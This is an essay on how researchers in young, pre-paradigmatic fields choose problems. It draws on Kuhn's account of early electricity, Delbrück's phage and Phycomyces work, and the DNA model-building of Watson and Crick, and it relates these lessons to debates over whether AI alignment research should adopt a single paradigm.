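# How researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field should choose problems: lessons from early molecular biology and computing

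## What choosing a problem means when a field has no shared paradigm

Researchers in an established science inherit most of their problems. A doctoral student in organic chemistry joins a group that already knows which questions are open, which instruments to use and what a referee will accept as an answer. In a young science nobody has settled these matters, so researchers must choose problems without knowing what will later count as progress. Such a field is called pre-paradigmatic because it does not yet have a paradigm, a shared set of achievements, concepts and standards from which researchers learn what counts as a problem or a solution. Molecular biology, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and computer science all began in roughly this condition. Many people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, believe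 their field is in it now.

Choosing which problem to work on is riskier in a field without a shared paradigm, because most of the field can choose badly together and have no agreed way of finding out. A chemist who chooses badly, by contrast, loses a few years.

### Before the first paradigm

The terms come from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that researchers in a mature science spend most of their careers on "normal science", solving puzzles under one paradigm until it fails badly enough that they replace it. The book's second chapter, "The Route to Normal Science", covers the period before a field has its first paradigm, with optics and electricity as the main examples.

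No single view of light prevailed before Newton. One school held that bodies give off particles of light, another that light is a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that something goes out from the eye and interacts with that medium. Each school built its case on the observations that its own theory explained best, and made ad hoc additions to explain the rest or left them for later. A writer on optics could take nothing for granted, so he started the subject again from its foundations, picked his experiments more or less freely, and wrote as much against the other schools as about light. Kuhn still counts these writers as scientists, but they had no way of combining their results.

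Early eighteenth-century researchers who called themselves "electricians" read one another's work and still disagreed about which effects mattered. One group took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as basic, treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. Another group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic and had as much trouble with conduction. A third started from conduction, thought of electricity as a fluid running through bodies, and could not explain several attractions and repulsions.

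Without a theory to rank them, all facts look equally relevant, and people collect whichever are easiest to find. Seventeenth-century "natural histories" of heat recorded heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated for any theory to explain. Such histories also left out relevant facts. Chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again because of electrical repulsion, but almost no early history of electricity mentions the bounce, because it looked mechanical.

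The quarrel ended when one school solved a problem the others could not ignore. If electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it, and in the 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin tried to explain the jar almost from the start of his electrical research, and his success did more than any other argument to win electricians over, though his theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn considers this normal. In his view, a paradigm wins by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that practitioners already regard as "acute", while its success on other problems is still only promised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, adherents change sides when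 one school impressively solves problems that the competing schools share.

Sometime between 1740 and 1780, electricians stopped arguing about foundations. They found few new kinds of effect in the half-century after 1740, but they studied the known ones with far better instruments. Experimenters who had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. Charles Coulomb, who already believed that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges and found a law describing it.

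The fluid school and the first group each committed themselves to a narrow part of the evidence, so commitment alone can't explain why the fluid school won. The first group's commitment led it away from conduction. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion", which is a reason to make some definite bet, but it doesn't explain how anyone in 1735 could have told the good bet from the bad one.

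A paradigm also gives researchers a criterion for choosing problems that they can assume have solutions. Kuhn calls such problems puzzles. He excludes a cure for cancer and a lasting peace because they may have no solution, and compares them to a jigsaw whose pieces come from two different boxes. Scientists advance quickly partly because they leave such problems alone, whereas engineers and many doctors must work on urgent problems whether or not they have the tools to solve them. Kuhn admits that a scientific community can also cut itself off from socially important problems because they cannot be stated in its concepts.

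### How far the label fits

James Conant, whose Harvard curriculum had first led Kuhn to read old science, wrote to him in June 1961 that he feared critics might dismiss him as a man who used "paradigm" as a "magic verbal wand". Kindi quotes the letter in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, along with similar complaints from others. The best-known came from Margaret Masterman, an admirer of Kuhn, who counted at least twenty-one senses of the word in his book. Her essay appeared in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970).

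In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn separated two meanings of "paradigm". He renamed everything a community shares (beliefs, values, techniques) the disciplinary matrix, and he called the concrete solved problems that students learn to imitate exemplars. He also withdrew the claim that early schools have no paradigm. He now thought that every school has one, and that maturity brings a particular kind, which picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to solving them and assures a clever practitioner of success. "Pre-paradigmatic" is therefore strictly a misnomer, but it survives because people need a word for a field with several schools and no common standard.

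Masterman's correction is more useful for thinking about a young field. She distinguished a field with no paradigm, where people collect stray facts and philosophise, from a field with too many. In the second kind, each group has a technique and solves real puzzles with it, sometimes at a high technical level. But each group's version of the subject is narrower than the subject itself, so the arguments about fundamentals continue and local progress never adds up to long-run progress. She put the psychological, social and information sciences of her day in this second category. A newcomer to such a field has plenty of solvable puzzles to choose from, but solving them may not advance the field in the long run.

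In the same volume, Karl Popper disputed Kuhn's history, pointing out that continuous and atomic theories of matter had competed since antiquity and that the discussion between them was fruitful throughout. Kuhn replied to critics who used this example by saying that the theory of matter belonged to no single community until about 1920, and that chemists of the early nineteenth century could share combining weights and the law of constant proportion while disagreeing over whether atoms exist. Kuhn conceded a good deal with this answer, because it implies that researchers can work together without agreeing on what their subject ultimately is, provided they agree on tools and on what a result looks like.

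Mathematics fits the pattern poorly, which matters because information theory and computational complexity are both mathematical. Kuhn set aside mathematics and astronomy because their first firm paradigms date from prehistory. Mehrtens, in *T. S. Kuhn's theories and mathematics*, rejected "revolution" and "crisis" as terms for the history of mathematics and kept only Kuhn's ideas about scientific communities. The mathematician Frank Quinn does see a revolution in mathematics between about 1890 and 1930. But he says mathematicians found their older material mostly correct and in need of more precision, whereas scientists in their revolutions threw out most of theirs as wrong. A sound theorem remains true even if it comes from a confused period, so mathematical work in a young field is less likely to be overturned, though it may still turn out to be of no use to anyone.

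Engineering departs from the pattern in another way, because it arises from an outside need. For this reason, Kuhn exempted technology, along with medicine and law, from his account of how disciplines form. An outside need can also provide an early test of success. People can see whether a bridge stands before they agree on a theory of structures.

### What a researcher chooses

Choosing a problem involves four decisions: the question, the object studied, the method and the test of success. A baker whose large loaves come out dense every winter faces all of them. The question might be why the loaves are dense or how to sell more bread, and the two lead to different work. The object could be the loaves themselves or small rolls from the same dough, which bake quickly enough for many trials a day. The method could be to vary the weights of the ingredients, or the time and temperature of the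 rise. The test could be the measured height of a loaf or whether customers come back. Two bakers can agree on the question and disagree on the other three decisions. The electricians were in much the same position, since they all wanted to know what electricity is but had no common view of which effects to study.

The rolls are a model system, meaning a simple organism, task or program that people study in the hope that the results will carry over to the harder thing they want to understand. Results transfer if they do carry over. A finding about yeast in rolls transfers well to a big loaf, but a finding about oven heat may not, because a roll cooks through far sooner. A problem's tractability is how likely a given amount of work is to produce progress on it, and its importance is how much a solution would be worth.

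Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a month of work on rolls has a 60 per cent chance of explaining why they are dense, and that the explanation has a 20 per cent chance of holding for loaves. The month then offers a 12 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.2) of fixing the loaves. Working on loaves directly would be the better choice even if it had only a 15 per cent chance of success. If the chance of transfer were 30 per cent, working on rolls would be better, with an 18 per cent chance of fixing the loaves. The baker can check for transfer in an afternoon by baking a loaf. In a pre-paradigmatic field, however, often nobody knows the chance of transfer, and researchers who guess differently about it will choose different work even if they agree on everything else.

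The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easy to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. The man in the joke knows where he lost his keys, but someone who doesn't know where to look may be right to start where searching takes little effort. An accusation of streetlight searching therefore needs some evidence about where the answer lies.

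### Alignment and the doubt about a single paradigm

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers who call the field pre-paradigmatic mean that its members disagree about what kind of system to study, what good behaviour would be, and which results count as progress. Experiments do not easily settle the last disagreement, because supporters of rival approaches can expect the same results from current systems and disagree only about whether those results will transfer to more capable systems that nobody can yet test. John Wentworth, one of the researchers who use the label, has also accused the field of searching under the streetlight, where it is easiest to look.

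In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi contrasted his field with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems require. A reader of a new complexity paper hardly needs to know who wrote it, because the result will be one of a few types, such as an algorithm or a lower bound (a proof that no method can use less than a certain amount of time or memory), and anyone with basic training knows where each type belongs. Shimi observed that readers usually place new alignment research by the author's name and some keywords.

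Shimi did not want alignment research to have a single paradigm, as complexity theory does, because he saw only two straightforward ways of getting one and thought both were mistakes. The first is to unite around a basic abstraction such as agency, hoping that a full understanding of it would make the solution obvious. But a field's first paradigm seldom suits the questions that later researchers consider fundamental, and moving from one paradigm to the next takes decades at best, so the understanding would come too late if very capable AI came sooner. The second is to agree on definitions of "AIs" and "well-behaved" and work only within them. Researchers would then make progress on a well-defined problem with no assurance that it was the right one. Shimi preferred to divide the labour, with several paradigms existing side by side. Some people would work out what systems developers are going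 to build, others would work out what good behaviour is, and others would look for solutions that assume particular answers to those two questions.

Readers objected that hardly anyone was demanding a single paradigm soon, and Shimi replied that he had met the demand only in private conversations. His argument about time does not depend on how common the demand was. The electricians argued over their foundations for decades, and they had no deadline. Kuhn's remarks about cancer and lasting peace suggest another worry, since alignment is also an urgent problem that may not have the form of a puzzle. Alignment researchers could acquire an excellent paradigm, with clear puzzles and rapid progress, by dropping the part of the problem that made it urgent. Keeping several paradigms has the drawback Masterman described, which is that many techniques each advance in their own area while researchers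 do not agree on whether the field as a whole is making progress.

### Judging past choices

The outcome alone doesn't show whether a problem was well chosen, because luck also affects it. To judge a decision made in 1940, we have to ask what the researcher knew at the time, what else they could have worked on, and what the choice produced, including unintended results. Franklin's attention to the Leyden jar looks inspired now. To show that it was a good choice and not just a lucky one, we would need to explain what a sensible electrician of the 1740s could see in the jar that he could not see in chaff bouncing off a charged object.

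Scientists' own picture of their past is poor evidence on this point. Kuhn observed that after a change of paradigm, they stop studying most of the books and articles from the old one and come to see history as a straight line to the present. They lose sight of the abandoned alternatives, and so of the reasons to think the choice was ever hard. Kuhn's own history is slanted too. Mizrahi argues in *Kuhnian History of Science and the "Great Man" of Science Model* that its episodes are mostly biographies of exceptional men.

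Famous successes would be misleading even if everyone remembered them accurately. Imagine that a hundred researchers each stake a career on one simple organism or one toy problem, and five succeed. A historian who studies those five will find that they were all bold and single-minded, but so were the ninety-five who failed. We can tell whether boldness made any difference only by studying the failures too. The most informative are failures by people who also succeeded, because their talent and training stay roughly the same while their choice of problem changes. There are several such failures in early molecular biology, cybernetics and computing. Some bias remains even with these cases, because celebrated scientists leave letters and papers about their failures, while unknown scientists usually leave nothing.

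## The phage group: starting with the simplest thing that reproduces

Max Delbrück, a German physicist who turned to biology, twice chose a simple organism and built a research programme on it. In the late 1930s he chose the viruses that infect bacteria. That work helped found molecular biology and brought him a share of the 1969 Nobel Prize in medicine. In the early 1950s he switched to a fungus that bends towards light, and he studied it until his death in 1981 without finding out how it senses the light. He reasoned in much the same way both times, so comparing the two choices gives us some chance of separating the effect of his reasoning from luck.

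### A physicist among fruit flies

Delbrück learned quantum mechanics at Göttingen and spent part of 1931 in Copenhagen with Niels Bohr, who liked to ask whether the ideas that had explained the atom might also apply to life. In a 1935 paper, Delbrück, the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation researcher K. G. Zimmer treated the gene as a molecule so stable that only a large jolt of energy could alter it. Nobody knew what the molecule was or how it copied itself. Two years later a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship took Delbrück to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he meant to learn fruit-fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group.

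In Harding's *Max Delbrück* (1979), a transcript of interviews from the previous year, Delbrück recalls that Morgan's colleague Alfred Sturtevant suggested he clear up some confusing results about the fruit fly's fourth chromosome and gave him papers to read. He couldn't follow them. Learning the vocabulary alone would have taken him weeks, and "every genotype was about a mile long". Sturtevant had offered him the kind of puzzle that Kuhn thought a mature science provides, but only people already trained in the field could understand the papers he needed to work on it.

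While Delbrück was away on a camping trip, he missed a seminar on bacteriophages (phages for short), the viruses that infect bacteria. He asked the speaker, a physical chemist named Emory Ellis, what it had been about. Ellis, who held a cancer research fellowship, had noticed in the cancer literature that viruses might play a part in the disease, and had decided that bacterial viruses might be the best ones to study. He knew no microbiology when he began. He put together simple equipment, got a strain of *Escherichia coli* from a friend and, from a litre of Los Angeles sewage, isolated a phage that attacked it.

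Ellis could count his viruses without seeing them. He spread a diluted sample of phage on a dish of nutrient jelly together with many bacteria, which grew overnight into a cloudy layer, or lawn. Wherever a phage particle infected a cell, the cell burst and released new phage, which infected the neighbouring cells and eventually left a clear hole about a millimetre wide. Each hole, or plaque, came from one particle. If a sample diluted a million times gives 50 plaques, the same volume of the original liquid held at least 50 million particles, and possibly more, since some particles fail to start a plaque. Delbrück told Harding that he had never dreamed of such "simple experiments on something like atoms in biology". He asked two colleagues whether joining Ellis was a good idea, and then stopped working on flies.

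### Timing one generation

In their only joint paper, published in 1939, Ellis and Delbrück turned plaque counting into a way to time phage reproduction. In a one-step growth experiment, the researcher mixes phage with bacteria for a few minutes so the particles can attach, then dilutes the mixture so heavily that any phages released later will rarely meet a fresh cell. This limits the experiment to a single round of infection. The researcher then takes samples every few minutes and counts the plaques each one produces.

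An infected cell that has not yet burst makes only one plaque, however many particles it contains, because they all come out in the same spot. The plaque count therefore stays level while the phages multiply inside the cells, climbs as the cells burst, and levels off again. The length of the first level stretch is the time the virus needs to reproduce, and the ratio of the second level to the first is the average number of offspring per infected cell. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, puts the time at about 20 minutes and the yield at a hundred particles or more. Ellis and Delbrück also found a way to measure the yield of individual cells, in what Hayes calls the single-burst experiment. They could now measure reproduction accurately without knowing anything about its chemistry.

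Delbrück was partly lucky to walk into Ellis's laboratory, but other people had already seen what phage could offer. The geneticist H. J. Muller had proposed it in 1922 as a simple model of the gene. Salvador Luria, a young Italian doctor, came to the same idea in Rome after reading the 1935 paper and then meeting a phage microbiologist on a stalled trolley car. Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had done careful experiments on phage before Delbrück arrived. Since people with such different training chose the same object, its advantages were probably visible at the time. But Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet soon moved to another field, and neither left students to continue the work, which suggests that a good choice of object isn't enough to start a field.

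The work nearly stopped a second time. After a year, the physician who funded Ellis's fellowship apparently decided that phage was too far from cancer, and Ellis went back to tumours in mice. Delbrück's own fellowship ran for another year, after which he lived for several months on money borrowed from friends. The Rockefeller Foundation then pointed him to a job teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville and paid half of his $2,500 salary so he could spend half his time on research. Phage was indeed a long way from cancer, as Ellis's funder thought, but the Rockefeller Foundation had not tied its money to a goal of that kind.

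### The slot machine and the resistant bacteria

Luria fled Paris by bicycle as the German army approached in June 1940, and met Delbrück in the United States that December. One of the first problems they took on was the old question of how bacteria become resistant to phage. When phage attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the cells die, but hours or days later it often turns cloudy again because a few resistant cells have survived and produced resistant descendants. Many bacteriologists thought contact with the virus had made the survivors resistant. Others thought a few cells had already become resistant by mutation, and the virus merely killed the rest. Testing the survivors again could not settle the matter, since both sides expected the survivors' offspring to resist the virus.

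Luria tried to measure the proportion of resistant cells and got a different answer every day. According to Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies*, he was teasing a colleague about losing money in a slot machine when the colleague hit a jackpot of about three dollars in dimes. Luria thought about how slot machines pay out and realised that the variation he had taken for a nuisance might be the answer. He wrote to Delbrück, who sent back a worked-out mathematical theory two weeks later.

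Suppose that contact with the virus causes resistance. Every cell then has the same small chance of surviving when the virus arrives, so similar cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors. The counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

If cells mutate at random while the culture grows, the final number of resistant cells depends on when the mutations occur. A cell that mutates two doublings before the end leaves four resistant descendants, and one that mutates nine doublings before the end leaves 512. Most cultures should then contain few or no resistant cells, while an occasional one contains hundreds, so the variance should be far larger than the mean.

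*Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) describes how Luria tested these predictions. He started each culture with only 50 to 500 cells, so that a resistant cell was very unlikely to be among them. He let the cultures grow to their limit, spread all or part of each one on a dish covered with virus, and counted the colonies that survived. To check that the counting itself did not cause the scatter, he also took ten samples from a single culture, and did this three times.

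| What Luria counted | Mean number of resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| Ten samples from another culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| Ten samples from a third culture | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 separate cultures | 26.8 | 1,217 |
| 12 separate cultures | 30 | 6,620 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

Colony counts varied about as much as expected by chance among samples from one culture, but up to two hundred times more among separate cultures. In the set of 12 cultures, one had 303 colonies, more than four-fifths of the total.

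The set of 87 also gave the mutation rate. Luria had plated the whole of each culture, and 29 of them, a third, contained no resistant cells, which means that no mutation had occurred in them. Although resistant cells come in clumps, the mutations are rare and independent, so the number per culture should follow a Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the share of cultures with no mutation is e^(−m). Since that share was 1/3, m = ln 3, or about 1.10 mutations per culture. Each culture had grown to about 240 million cells. Dividing 1.10 by 240 million, and multiplying by ln 2 to convert the paper's unit of time into cell divisions, gives 0.32 × 10⁻⁸, or about one chance in 300 million that a bacterium would become resistant in each division cycle.

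In almost every experiment, the cultures varied even more than the theory predicted. When Luria and Delbrück estimated the mutation rate from the average number of resistant cells, they also got a figure about five times higher than the one from the cultures that had none. They attributed both discrepancies to an excess of cultures with very large numbers of resistant cells, possibly because growing cells mutate more often than crowded ones. Neither discrepancy supports the rival hypothesis, which predicted almost no extra scatter. Luria and Delbrück claimed proof only "in our case".

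That caution was wise, because they had been lucky in their choice of strain. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that about half of bacteria carry CRISPR systems, which let a cell acquire immunity to a virus and pass it to its descendants. The strain Luria used had no working CRISPR system. If it had, both hypotheses might have been partly true and the counts much harder to interpret. The review *What is mutation?* describes later work showing that stress can raise the rate at which bacteria mutate, so mutation is not always as independent of the environment as the 1943 experiment suggested.

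The paper persuaded people that bacteria have genes that mutate as those of other organisms do, which many biologists had doubted. The geneticist Evelyn Witkin, then a student, had to report on it to a class. In Gitschier's interview *It Was Heaven*, Witkin remembers "jumping up and down with excitement" during the report, because bacteria multiply every 20 minutes and a billion of them fit in a test tube. Her teacher told her to spend the summer at Cold Spring Harbor, the laboratory on Long Island where Luria and Delbrück would be working.

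### Turning the choice into a field

Phage research before Delbrück looked much like electrical research before Franklin. The electron microscopist Thomas Anderson, who later worked with the group, recalled Delbrück's first three phage papers as a "little green island of logic" in a mud-flat of conflicting reports and pointless quarrels. The reports conflicted partly because most researchers isolated their own phages and grew them on their own bacteria, so nobody could compare results. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, under which members agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which grow on the same strain, *E. coli* B.

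By then Luria and Delbrück had recruited Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis who liked to work alone, and the three formed the core of the phage group. Delbrück wanted its members to share their work and ideas without worrying about who made a discovery first, a practice he had copied from Bohr's circle. When members put off writing up their results, he took them to Caltech's marine station for three days and ordered them to write, while his wife Manny typed.

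Luria thought that phage research would never become important unless more people joined, and in 1945 Delbrück taught the first summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers. Delbrück had tried to teach the same material at Vanderbilt and found that the undergraduates could not divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴. The course ran for 26 consecutive years and took well over 400 students. Hayes counts about 130 in the first ten courses, of whom at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Many of the others could at least read and judge a phage paper. The annual meetings began in 1947 with eight people and later drew hundreds.

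Some of the 30 would have entered the field anyway, since they were already interested in phage when they signed up. But the course gave them all the same techniques and the same idea of a good experiment. Luria, Delbrück and Hershey did not know what a gene was made of, and they didn't need to agree about it. They agreed on the materials, on how to count, and on what a result looked like, much as nineteenth-century chemists shared combining weights while they argued about atoms. Gunther Stent, a member of the group, thought the group's main achievement was to bring new standards of experimental design and reasoning into microbial genetics, which settled questions that had been in dispute for ten years or more.

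Shared strains and careful habits also hid some phenomena. The T phages always kill the cells in which they multiply. Some other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium, which passes them on to its offspring until something triggers them to multiply. This condition, lysogeny, never shows up in experiments with T phages. Luria and Delbrück knew of it in 1943 but treated it only as a complication to rule out, by checking that their resistant bacteria carried no hidden virus. André Lwoff of the Pasteur Institute in Paris took up lysogeny in about 1949, and American phage workers then began going to Paris to do research.

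The group also missed that daylight can revive bacteria and phages damaged by ultraviolet light. Luria, Delbrück and others had measured survival after ultraviolet exposure many times, always under the same lighting. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco discovered the effect because they sometimes left their dishes or water baths near a window. Delbrück drew a "principle of limited sloppiness" from this, and told Harding that Luria had probably missed several discoveries by being too careful. Kelner was furious at the suggestion that he had been sloppy.

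### The paradox that never came

Delbrück took up phage hoping to find something like the crisis that had produced quantum mechanics, not to found bacterial genetics. Early in the twentieth century, physicists had expected to explain the atom as a small mechanical system. Once they knew it had a nucleus and electrons, they could show that no such system would behave as atoms do, and in 1913 Bohr escaped the contradiction with assumptions that disgusted many of his colleagues. The theory that followed required physicists to accept that some measurements exclude each other. Locating an electron exactly, for instance, disturbs the atom so much that its energy becomes uncertain. Bohr called the resulting descriptions complementary and suggested in a 1932 lecture that biology might contain a similar case. Perhaps an experimenter could observe an organism as a living thing or find out where all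 its molecules are, but not both.

In *A Physicist Looks at Biology* (1949), an address to the Connecticut Academy of Arts and Sciences, Delbrück admitted that biology had not yet produced any clear paradoxes. He thought none would appear until researchers had analysed living cells in far greater detail, and he wanted them to do this without worrying whether their theories contradicted molecular physics. He suggested that even replication might lie beyond the strict application of quantum mechanics.

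Delbrück had hoped that studying reproduction would uncover a paradox that might lead to new laws of physics, but Hayes concludes that there was none to find. When Delbrück learned in 1953 that DNA was a double helix, whose structure suggested how it might be copied, he thought it was obviously right, and the chemistry was ordinary. His hope was still useful, because it had led him to look for the simplest thing that reproduces. Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?*, which repeated the idea that living matter might reveal new laws of physics, drew a number of other physicists into biology. But the hope also gave Delbrück a reason to expect little from chemistry.

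Delbrück had never studied biochemistry and did not want to spend time learning it. Biochemists in the 1940s mostly traced how cells convert one small molecule into another, and he thought they could go on doing so forever without learning what a gene is. Even the finding that each gene controls one enzyme did not explain how a gene makes an enzyme or how it makes another gene. In 1978 he still considered these doubts justified, and attributed his arrogance about them to a "personality defect". His criticism of the biochemistry of the time was reasonable, but chemical methods could still help a geneticist who asked a different question.

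By then phage was also looking less simple. In a 1946 lecture, Delbrück admitted that he and his colleagues had found no way to count the viruses inside a cell before it burst. His colleague A. H. Doermann later did so by breaking cells open early. He found no infectious particles for about the first 12 minutes, so the invading virus evidently broke up or changed form before it multiplied. In a 1949 talk, Delbrück said that phage was in some ways a harder case than an ordinary dividing cell, since one particle produced several hundred instead of two, and related phages in the same cell exchanged genetic traits. He considered using radioactive tracers to follow the raw materials that the cell builds into new viruses, but could not see how this would reveal the chemical mechanism of replication.

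### Avery's DNA and Hershey's

Part of the answer had been available for several years. Oswald Avery, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, studied pneumococci, bacteria that surround themselves with a capsule of complex sugar. An extract of one type could make bacteria of another type produce the first type's capsule, and their descendants went on producing it. Most people assumed that the sugar itself caused this by acting like a seed crystal, in which case the effect had little to do with genes. Avery and his colleagues purified the active substance and found that it was DNA.

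Delbrück was one of the first people to hear of Avery's result. He and Luria had both visited Avery while the work was in progress. In 1943, the year he and Luria published their own paper, Delbrück stood in the office of Avery's brother Roy, a microbiologist at Vanderbilt, and read a long handwritten letter describing the result. He remembered it as a total shock. Yet the phage group did almost nothing about the result after Avery published it in 1944.

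Hayes gives several reasons that he finds understandable. Avery had changed a single trait in a single species. Chemists thought of DNA as a "stupid" molecule that repeated the same four units and could hardly carry complex information, and sceptics suspected that a trace of protein in the extract had caused the change. Rollin Hotchkiss spent the following years purifying the DNA further to rule this out. Hayes thinks the strongest reason was that the problem looked biochemical and had been solved with biochemical methods. Luria later said that he and Delbrück had reacted against biochemistry, partly without realising it. They defined a gene by its behaviour and, he said, had not thought it very important whether it was protein or nucleic acid.

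In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase used phage, which is roughly half protein and half DNA, to test which of the two carries genetic information. Only the protein contains sulphur, and nearly all the phosphorus is in the DNA, so they could label the protein with radioactive sulphur and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages attach to bacteria, sheared off what remained outside with a kitchen blender, and measured where each label had gone. The DNA had entered the cells, which went on to produce new phages, while most of the protein had stayed outside as empty shells.

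The result covered most of the protein but not all of it, so a sceptic could have raised the same objection as before, that a little protein had gone in with the DNA and carried the instructions. Hayes considers the experiment less rigorous than Avery's, yet it was the one that convinced the phage group. This was probably partly because it came from a founder of the group and used a virus they all knew, and partly because Hotchkiss had made Avery's case much stronger by 1952, so the two results supported each other.

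In 1949 Delbrück had doubted a different tracer experiment, one that involved labelling the raw materials to see how a cell assembles new viruses. Hershey and Chase instead labelled the parent virus to see which part of it entered the cell. Their result identified the genetic material but did not explain how it is copied, so in a narrow sense Delbrück's doubt was still justified. He had judged the method by one possible use and overlooked a question it could answer.

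### Phycomyces

By about 1950 Delbrück felt that phage was "in good hands", and he began looking for a simple organism in which to study how a cell senses a signal from outside, such as light, and turns it into a response. He already had a candidate for a general law in Weber's law, which he had spoken of admiringly in 1949. It holds that the smallest change an organism can detect is a fixed proportion of the existing stimulus. If a cell in 100 units of light can just detect an extra 5, then in 1,000 units it needs an extra 50. Physiologists had lost interest in the law, and he wondered whether they had overlooked a clue to how living cells are organised.

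Delbrück started with purple bacteria that swim towards light. The microbiologist C. B. van Niel had told him of experiments in which the bacteria detected 10 per cent differences in brightness, whether the light was very dim or a billion times brighter. Delbrück thought that only a general and very simple mechanism could work over such a range. The experiments turned out to be wrong, and the true range was a factor of about 100.

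He then chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus that sends up tall stalks with a ball of spores on top. The stalks grow towards light, against gravity, into the wind and away from nearby objects, and they adjust to light over a ten-billion-fold range, about the same as the human eye. As with phage, he picked the simplest organism he could find that did what interested him, hoping the results would apply to more complicated ones. He gathered a group, and from the mid-1960s he held eight summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, which attracted more than 100 people in all. In 1956 he and Werner Reichardt published a model of how the fungus adapts to light. It influenced research on other senses, though it later proved adequate only for adaptation to the dark. In his last paper, in 1981, he and his colleagues reported good evidence that the light-sensitive substance is a flavin, a relative of vitamin B2,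 but they still did not know exactly which compound it was or how it produced a response.

Chisholm (2014), in *Deep Reads*, writes that Delbrück studied the fungus "to little avail", and compares him with other phage researchers who moved to new organisms in the same period. Seymour Benzer took up fruit flies, Sydney Brenner a small worm and George Streisinger the zebrafish, and each helped to start a thriving field. Hayes judges Delbrück less harshly, pointing out that when he died, nobody had made a breakthrough on the basic mechanism in any other organism either.

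Part of the trouble was that *Phycomyces* was hard to work with. A phage reproduces in half an hour, but the sexual cycle of *Phycomyces* takes several months. Each spore contains many nuclei, and the two mating types differed in much of their genetic background, which made crosses hard to interpret. Researchers also couldn't analyse electrical signals in it, as they did in animal nerves and sense organs. Delbrück granted this, but thought the fungus could still help explain the steps between the stimulus and the electrical response. No one else from the phage group followed him into the work.

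Light sensing may also have been a different kind of problem from phage reproduction. Every phage has to copy its genes, so it was reasonable to expect one basic process. An organism that senses light over a huge range of brightness may use several separate mechanisms that evolution added one at a time, as the human eye combines a pupil that widens with changes in the nerves behind it. Delbrück had warned an audience in 1949 that natural selection can make a complicated mechanism look like a simple law, and compared it to an assistant who discards the data that would upset the professor. In 1978 he told Harding that he still did not know whether he had been studying one basic process or a collection of separate mechanisms.

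He could not have settled that question in advance, but the slow life cycle was a known drawback when he chose the fungus. One colleague suggested to Hayes that the work might have gone faster if the group had put more early effort into the fungus's genetics and biochemistry. They had concentrated on its physiology and produced many models with little strong evidence behind them. Better genetic methods did arrive, including a way to combine nuclei from different strains by microsurgery. By the early 1980s, researchers were using large collections of mutants to work out the order of steps in the fungus's sensory pathways.

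## The double helix and the genetic code: when theory worked and when it failed

James Watson took his doctorate under Luria and then moved into the chemistry that the phage group had mostly avoided. Between 1951 and 1953 he and Francis Crick, a physicist retraining in biology at Cambridge, worked out the structure of DNA by building models that had to fit other people's measurements. Crick and a wider circle then spent much of the 1950s trying to deduce how DNA specifies proteins. They produced many ingenious answers, nearly all of them wrong. Several of the same people worked on both problems, so talent can't explain the difference in results.

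### Building a model of DNA

At a meeting in Naples in the spring of 1951, Watson saw an X-ray photograph of DNA that Maurice Wilkins had brought from King's College London. X-rays passing through a material make a pattern of sharp spots only if its atoms repeat regularly. Watson already thought genes were DNA, as Avery's work suggested. He recalls in his memoir *The Double Helix* (1968) that the photograph convinced him the structure of genes could be solved. That autumn he moved to the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where he met Crick, who was supposed to be writing a thesis on proteins.

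Linus Pauling, a chemist at Caltech, had just shown them a method. In 1951 he published the alpha helix, a coil found in many proteins, which he had worked out by building models using the known length and angle of every bond. Researchers at the Cavendish had tried the same problem a year earlier and failed. They had allowed a rigid, flat link in the chain to twist freely, and had considered only helices with a whole number of amino acids per turn, when the alpha helix has about 3.6.

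DNA is a chain of sugars and phosphates. Each sugar has one of four bases attached to it, adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). Chemists knew the bond lengths, but not how many chains ran together or whether the bases pointed inwards or outwards. In November 1951 Watson and Crick built a model of three chains with the phosphates in the middle. Phosphates are negatively charged and repel one another, so the model needed positive ions, such as magnesium, to hold its core together. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist who was studying DNA fibres at King's, came to see it and pointed out that magnesium ions in wet DNA would be surrounded by water and couldn't hold the core together. Watson had also misremembered a figure from one of her talks, and the model had room for only about a tenth of the water that DNA holds. The head of the Cavendish told the pair to leave DNA to King's.

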